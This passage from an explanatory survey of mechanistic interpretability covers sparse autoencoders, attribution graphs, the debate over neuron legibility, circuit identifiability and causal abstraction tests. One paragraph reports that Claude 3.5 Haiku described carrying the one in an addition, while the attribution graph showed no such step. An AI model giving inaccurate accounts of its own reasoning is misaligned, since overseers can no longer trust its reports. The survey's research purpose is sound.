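*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The *W*s and *b*s are numbers that the autoencoder learns. In the basic version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in *f*, so most entries of *f* end up at zero. A model with 1,000 activations at some point in the network might get a dictionary of 16,000 features, of which about 50 are active for any one token. Each column of *W*₂ holds the direction for one feature. To name a feature, researchers look at the passages in which it is most active, or have a language model do so.

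Many of these features are easier to name than neurons are. But the formula rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, not how the model later uses its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that other decompositions are possible. Being easy to name therefore doesn't make these features the variables the model itself uses.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

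The simplest way to measure the loss of information is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. To study circuits of features, researchers need reconstructions at several layers at once, which may reduce performance further.

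Bushnaq thinks the usual way of reporting results hid how much autoencoders miss. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes far more computation than the last. An autoencoder might therefore miss half, or even 90 percent, of a model's features and still add only a fraction of a unit to the error. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that errors are hard to convert reliably into amounts of computation, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

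In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training examples. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

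This result casts doubt on the hope that dictionaries contain the concepts people care about. The probe shows that information about harmful intent was present in the activations in a simple form, yet no single feature captured it. But someone has to choose what a probe should detect and label examples of it, whereas a dictionary might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

There is also a problem with treating features as directions. If a direction stands for a concept, moving the activations further along it should give more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that made a model do a different task when added at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of directions that each produced one task but, when added together, produced an unrelated one. A name for a direction can therefore be right at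 one strength and wrong at another, although Hewitt built these directions deliberately and his results don't show that models use such directions without this intervention.

### Tracing a computation through features

Even a complete list of features would not explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried to trace the steps in between with attribution graphs. They trained a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce what a model's neurons compute using a small number of active features. An attribution graph shows a prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, with lines showing how strongly each contributed to the others. The researchers kept the most influential parts of the graph and grouped similar features. They then tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model to see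 whether its output changed as expected.

When transcoder features replaced the neurons, the model's top choice for the next token matched the original model's only about half the time. Each graph therefore includes error terms for the activity the features miss. It also leaves out how the attention patterns were computed, so it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly from that quarter.

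One of the successes is the graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which shows two parallel paths. On the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 make answers around 92 more likely. On the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 makes answers that end in 5 more likely. Claude's own explanation was that it carried the one, but the graph shows no such step. The final-digit feature was also active in text with no written sum, for example when the model had to predict the year in which a journal published a particular volume. This makes the feature more convincing as a part of the model, because it does the same job where the researchers weren't looking for addition.

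This is a good explanation of a narrow ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current methods still typically explain only a small subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

To describe a model in a way that applies to every prompt, researchers would have to read its weights and not only the activity they produce on one text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this would be difficult even with perfect features. Every layer of a model reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. This list is too short to give each feature its own place, so unrelated features can appear strongly connected. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features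 were never active together in millions of tokens, so a researcher who read those connections as parts of a mechanism would be describing interactions that do not happen.

### The case for going back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attempts to get around polysemantic neurons, and their drawbacks are justified only if neurons really are unusable. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists what researchers lose when they interpret one of these additional networks instead of the model's own neurons. Reading the neurons directly requires no additional trained network, and researchers can remove those neurons from the model to see what changes. They can also repeat the reading on other models of the same design.

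In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in an essay that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons as meaningful units, including evidence he had helped to produce. Closer study showed that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

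The other classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

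Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense, and superposition had seemed to explain why. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer methods that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and could interpret all of them. The smaller versions did not mix unrelated things in one neuron. For example, they used one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

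This is strong evidence about InceptionV1. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have remained when the size stayed the same, and the smallest networks should have had the most. The evidence is weaker for language models, which have to store vast numbers of unrelated facts as well as recognise objects.

Other results support the idea that a network's design affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. Another language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent when the neurons came from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would have been right 50 percent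 of the time. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect interpretable neurons. If activations can't be negative and activity uses energy, then under the paper's assumptions the best code gives each neuron a single meaning. But neurons in most recent language models can have negative activations, so this result doesn't apply directly to those models.

### What "one main job" means

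Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons because activations can be negative. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Each neuron in these models multiplies two numbers to get its activation, then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. A strong negative activation therefore adds the reverse of what a strong positive one adds, and it often occurs in different texts.

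In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. These figures can't be compared with the 1.7 percent from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard have all changed. Counting poles also makes the result look better, because a neuron with one job for positive activations and an unrelated job for negative ones counts as two poles with one job each. By the old standard, that neuron is polysemantic.

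Whether a neuron has one job or several depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might easily conclude that it had two unrelated jobs.

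If recursive generalization is right, things share a neuron for a reason that researchers can find by watching the model train, whereas under superposition the sharing is more or less an accident. Knowing the reason doesn't make the neuron any easier to use in a circuit, because when it becomes active, a researcher still has to work out whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself". The claim also needs a test that doesn't depend on someone judging that an offshoot is reasonable, since almost any two things could count as related with enough intermediate steps.

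Cammarata says the percentages depend on how closely related two things must be to count as one, and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. His tools mistakenly listed unrelated functions for that neuron because they used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

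### Testing neurons by what they do

Earlier work had suggested that neurons were better units than most researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire then tested his claims more precisely. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. When the team switched off the 92.2 percent of expert neurons with the weakest activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Neurons therefore have most of their influence when they are strongly active, which is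 also when they are easiest to describe.

A 2.9 percent rise in error isn't negligible by Bushnaq's standard. Under a scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, which relates a model's error to the computation used to train it, the rise roughly corresponds to losing a little under half of that computation. That is still much less than Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders in 2024, though the models and methods differ.

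Tigges and colleagues judged what a neuron does by its connections as well as by the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activity into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but say those have only a few modes.

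They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested whether the descriptions were good enough to make predictions:

| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95 percent accuracy |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token, in place of the real ones | Repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
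| Write new text to activate it | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. Even a description as vague as "something about the United States" might separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. The other two are harder. To simulate a neuron, a description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word, and the test on new texts shows that the descriptions don't just summarise passages the researchers already had.

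Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view through research at Anthropic, described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. To interpret what it adds, they used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to see which concepts are present partway through a model's calculation.

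One neuron in one of Meta's Llama models is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", even though the two topics seem unrelated. The neuron's automated description, which was based only on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, because researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret them.

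A neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once, so the 1 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 99 percent of neurons each have a single meaning. For tracing a circuit on a particular prompt, though, it is the figure that matters, because a neuron with several meanings does little harm if only one applies at a time and the context shows which.

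### Where superposition may remain

Even if neurons don't use superposition, other parts of a network may. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs much more compression than the neurons do. In Qwen3-32B, for example, about 1.6 million neurons have to pass information through a list of 5,120 numbers per token. She adds that a method for splitting a network's weights into working components found fewer components than neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons used superposition.

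This view fits both sides' findings. Neurons could be understandable individually, as Goodfire's researchers say, while the connections between them remain full of the interference that Turner and colleagues describe. Researchers who switched from sparse autoencoders to neurons would still have to work out which connections matter.

The experts MIT Technology Review interviewed or quoted were less impressed with Cammarata's essay than many readers online. As *Media Monitor* reports, Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton, whose team at ARC failed to explain a network with 432 weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public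 an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

These reactions came before the experiments published in November by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap. "Little more than a hunch" no longer fairly describes the evidence that neurons are legible. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with such evidence, because it is about how much of a model anyone understands, and a researcher can name many parts without knowing what they do together.

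### Legible parts and an understood whole

The number of parts that matter at any one moment is large and grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test from one model to 23. It measured how many of each model's most active neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

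| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the method. Larger models usually make smaller errors, so 2.9 percent of a larger model's error is a stricter limit. However, the increase appears in all four families.

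inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. If the neurons in a layer don't have to fill fixed quotas and all compete in one ranking, it needs 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but the study has not checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model. Nor does it test whether neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

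The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Describing each of them in ten words would take nearly three million words, but answering a particular question would require only some of those descriptions. For example, a doctor who wanted to know why the model told a patient to lie down in a dark room would need only the neurons that made it choose that advice over emergency care. To find them, researchers have to trace how neurons affect one another, which can be hard even if they can interpret every neuron perfectly.

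Legible neurons are also more like labelled molecules than like the few high-level variables that physicists use to explain a gas. The labels might make it easier to find a good coarse-graining, for instance by showing that thousands of neurons all track how urgent a patient's symptoms are. But someone still has to find that grouping and check that the model's advice depends on it.

That is why Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent can both be reasonable, although neither is a precise measurement. Cammarata is counting the parts whose function he can name. Hilton seems to be estimating how much of a model's computation anyone could reconstruct, and naming the functions of parts is only a first step towards that.

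testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's results but says nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on their unpublished designs. The post also recalls the original purpose of mechanistic interpretability, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. Goodfire's descriptions predict when a neuron will be active. To serve that purpose, researchers would have to combine many such descriptions into a prediction of what the model will write, and then check it on prompts that played no part in producing the descriptions.

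## When several explanations fit, how can anyone tell which is right?

Suppose researchers combine many descriptions of neurons into an account of how a model reaches its answers, and the account predicts those answers. Another team might have a different account that predicts them equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence.

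### Two mechanisms in one tiny network

XOR is a function that takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The following invented network computes it with four neurons:

| *a*, *b* | Neuron 1: max(0, *a* − *b*) | Neuron 2: max(0, *b* − *a*) | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 | Neuron 3: *a* + *b* | Neuron 4: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | Neuron 3 − 2 × neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
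| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 detects "*a* but not *b*", and neuron 2 detects "*b* but not *a*". Neurons 3 and 4 together compute "at least one, but not both". The network adds the results of the two pairs and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. If we switch off either pair, every answer stays right.

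A researcher who happened to switch off neurons 3 and 4 would conclude that neurons 1 and 2 are the mechanism, while a colleague who switched off 1 and 2 would conclude that it is 3 and 4. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't settle it, because both have two neurons. Philosophers call this overdetermination: each of several causes would have been enough by itself. The network actually uses both circuits, but a method that stops at the first sufficient one will miss that.

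Single neurons can be ambiguous too. Neuron 3 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we count anything above 0 as "yes", it computes OR, but if we count only 2, it computes AND. The rest of the calculation rules out the second reading, because two copies of AND don't give enough information to recover the answer. In larger networks, many such readings remain possible.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every circuit. One network computed XOR, a function with four possible inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that each gave every answer correctly on its own, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

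They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might carry out either one. They found 159 places that passed the standard test, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But language models also have far more room for redundant mechanisms, and nobody can list all their circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ from their tiny ones, but say someone has to show why the problem would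 disappear.

### How to test an algorithm against a network

The test that those 159 places passed comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The network must produce the same outputs as the algorithm, and the two must also respond in the same way when we change a step in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network.

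Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a network that takes four bits. A simple algorithm for its task has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two bits are equal.
2. Check whether the last two bits are equal.
3. Answer 1 if both checks gave the same result, and 0 otherwise.

Two neurons in the network correspond to step 1. One computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), so their values are equal exactly when the first two bits match.

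Suppose we give the network the input 1, 0, 1, 1. The first check fails, the second succeeds, and the answer is 0. We then run it on 1, 1, 1, 1, record the values of the two neurons, and paste them into the first run. If the neurons carry the result of step 1, the network should now answer 1, as if the first check had succeeded, and it does. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

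Testing an explanation by pasting values into the model is much stricter than comparing outputs, but it can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that a pasted value can switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The output then changes as predicted, even though the explanation misdescribes how the model usually works. They called this an interpretability illusion. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Wu and others replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if control is the aim, but an engineer who wants to know what the model will do without intervention needs to know which pathway it normally uses.

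### When the mapping does the work

In the four-bit example, a very simple rule connects the neurons to the algorithm: check whether two numbers are equal. In a language model, the result of a step may be spread over thousands of neurons, so researchers train a mapping to find it. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the space of activations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit.

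Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit, passing the test does not show which algorithm a network uses. Under fairly mild assumptions, if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task there is a mapping that makes the network pass. The main assumption is that every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from its trace, carry out the algorithm itself, and write in activations that produce the required output, so the network can pass by merely storing the input.

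Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. Under early accounts, a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs the system's states with the program's. Critics objected that, with a clever enough mapping, almost anything would count as running almost any program.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues went further in their experiments. They gave Pythia language models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated mapping, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 percent for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

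The theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In a separate test on a small network, Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms. For one of them, no mapping they tried scored above about 50 percent, probably because even the most complicated mapping wasn't powerful enough.

Linear mappings did distinguish trained from untrained models. On the largest Pythia model they tested, a linear mapping came close to a perfect score only after full training, and the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as training went on. A linear mapping that works on a trained model and fails on a random copy is therefore evidence. But allowing only linear mappings assumes that models store information linearly, and they may not store all of it that way. In the small network, one step seemed to fade in the third layer under linear mappings but was easy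 to find there with a complicated one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

### Checking methods on systems with a known answer

In their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording tested neuroscientists' methods for analysing brains by applying them to a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the chip, which was used in early Atari and Apple computers, and ran three video games on it.

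One way to study a system is to damage a part and see what stops working. Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only the game Donkey Kong from starting. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need and the other games did not, so the result doesn't show that they are dedicated to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in producing it. The measurements were correct, but they gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

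Researchers who switch off neurons in a language model run the same risk when they name a neuron after the one task that fails. They can at least test the neuron on many more tasks, and replace its values with those it takes on other inputs.

Naming a part after the inputs that activate it most has a similar weakness. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found the BERT neuron whose pattern vanished on a different dataset, attributed this illusion partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of English. A hypothetical neuron that responds to lists of names, for example, might seem to detect football teams when tested on sports reports and royal families when tested on history books. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every description on several datasets. Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers moved away from studying individual neurons.

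Language models don't come with a correct explanation to check against, but researchers can build a known circuit into one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier work for whether they preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depended on them alone, and whether they had unnecessary parts. The hard-coded circuits behaved as an ideal circuit should, while those that researchers had discovered in trained Transformers met the standards to varying degrees.

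### Controls for false discoveries

Another check is to run a method where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 regions that do nothing and accept a 5 percent chance of error on each, about 50 will seem to respond.

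*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same exercise with a language model, an untrained BERT network with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe trained on its activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even random weights preserve some trace of which words a sentence contains. The probe could use that information even though the network had not computed anything about sentiment. Other researchers have found apparently meaningful sparse autoencoder features in Transformers with random weights.

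The paper separates four problems that need different remedies:

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A pattern appears in one sample of reviews and not in the next | New data, and corrections for the number of tests |
| Unsuitable type of explanation | Even the best linear rule predicts the network badly | Reporting how much error remains |
| Several explanations fit equally well | The two pairs of neurons in the XOR network | More kinds of intervention, or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation |
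| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A probe finds sentiment in a random network, and someone says the network computes it | Comparison with a randomised network |

Comparing the trained network with randomised ones can take little computation. If training made no difference, the chance that the trained network would score higher than all 20 randomised versions is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. This test catches the probe's mistake but can't choose between the two pairs in the XOR network, since both play a real part in its computation. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

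### Adding on a clock

Researchers can use modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic in which 8 + 7 = 3, to check whether these difficulties arise in a case they understand well. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) explains how a one-layer Transformer performed this addition on a clock with 113 hours. For a while this was probably the best-understood network that had learned its algorithm from examples.

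The procedure is easy to follow on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

- 8 is (−0.5, −0.87)
- 7 is (−0.87, −0.5)

It then combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

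The results are 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't have to check whether 15 is more than 12, because angles repeat after a full turn.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from 90°. The right answer gets 1, but its neighbours get 0.87, so a little noise could tip the choice. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other angles per hour and adds up the scores:

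| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With two angles, the right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1.

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock algorithm. Both place numbers on a circle, but the Pizza algorithm then takes the point halfway between the two numbers being added. For 8 and 7, this is (−0.68, −0.68). For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is (0.68, 0.68). The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same straight line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line, much as one might identify a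 slice of pizza, without multiplying sines and cosines.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 2 and 8, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify the answer. The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied added on clocks with an odd number of hours, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, and they used several angles to compensate for pairs that were nearly opposite. But their scores still depended on how far apart the two numbers were, whereas a network that uses the Clock algorithm is about equally confident for every pair. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell which algorithm a network used even when all the answers were the same.

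Small changes in a network's design or starting weights determined which method it learned, and some networks used several at once. Nobody could therefore assume that another network trained on the same sums worked like the first, though this didn't refute the explanation of the first. The case is more encouraging than the XOR experiments because the rival explanations led to different predictions that someone could check.

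### What makes one explanation better?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It must be about the network itself, not the software around it.
- It must refer to things that really exist in the network, not just tell a helpful story.
- It must trace causes step by step.
- It must be possible for evidence to prove it wrong.

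They also distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The Clock explanation, applied to a Pizza network, would be only behaviourally faithful, because it would give the right sums through steps the network doesn't use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. A calculation does have only one complete causal history, but that history is the record of every activation, and people want something shorter. The 45,000 readings of the XOR network are all shortened versions of the same history. Comparing an explanation's steps with the model's activations also requires a mapping between them, so Sutter and colleagues' problem applies here too.

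Scientists in other fields often have several theories that fit the data, and choose among them by what philosophers call explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, collects these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They include accuracy, simplicity, bringing many facts under one principle, and being hard to vary, which is the physicist David Deutsch's standard. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. The Clock explanation is hard to vary because a network with different angles would give different scores, while an unrestricted mapping is very easy to vary because it could be adjusted to support almost any algorithm.

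Explanatory virtues such as simplicity narrow the choice but don't always settle it. Méloux and colleagues kept only the simplest circuits that reproduced the behaviour and still had many left. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Preferring explanations that cover many cases may be more useful, since an explanation that works for one function in one network will often fail for another.

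### Can several explanations be true together?

A common reply is that different explanations can all be true because they describe different levels, as Marr's three accounts of a cash register do. This works when the explanations answer different questions. For example, "the network adds numbers on a clock" and "the network uses the Pizza algorithm" are compatible, because the second describes how the network does the addition.

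Some explanations that seem to compete are translations of each other. Geiger and colleagues describe the four-bit task a second way, using the variables "are the first two bits equal?" and "what is the final answer?" This description can leave out the check on the last two bits, because those bits are equal exactly when the final answer matches the first check. Changing the first check changes the answer in the original description but not in the new one, where the answer is a separate variable. However, changing the first check while holding the answer fixed amounts to changing both checks in the original description, so the two descriptions agree about everything once we translate the interventions.

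McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They say the supposedly different methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which the network combines several rough clues about the answer until only one number fits them all. The table of scores above works this way. If they are right, "Clock" and "Pizza" networks share an explanation at that level but still differ below it.

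Explanations conflict when they address the same behaviour at the same level and can't both be right about what some change would do. Suppose one team says a medical chatbot estimates how dangerous a headache is, while another says it reacts to the word "sudden". Both explanations might fit every message on record, but they predict different replies to a patient who writes that the pain "hit me like a hammer". Saying that they describe different levels wouldn't resolve that conflict. Researchers can test the two predictions by sending the chatbot that message.

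*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a sensible general rule. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, which explanation does best is a matter of fact, though there may be a tie. They have to report their choices, because they could pick questions that favour an explanation they already like. Asking fewer questions can't break a tie, because only the questions they ask can rule out an explanation.

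### What counts as a circuit?

Part of the disagreement over circuits is about what the word means. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a part of a network's computation that consists of features and the weights connecting them. *Week 8*, a course page from Northeastern University, defines it as a minimal, faithful part of the network that carries out a specific behaviour. By the first definition, all four neurons in the XOR network can form one circuit. By the second, each pair is a circuit but the four together are not, because two of them are unnecessary.

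The answer also depends on what researchers treat as a feature. A reply to the forum question *What is a circuit in interpretability* points out that different methods for finding features are likely to give different results. Even the people who find a circuit can change their minds about it, as Cammarata did about the one that first illustrated superposition.

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by trying to explain how training produces circuits. One popular idea compares this process to evolution, with circuits surviving or dying out. The essay argues that this idea makes very different predictions depending on how a circuit and its environment are defined, and that the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. In the XOR network, for example, the two pairs of neurons compete for the same role if each pair is a circuit, but not if all four neurons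 form a single circuit.

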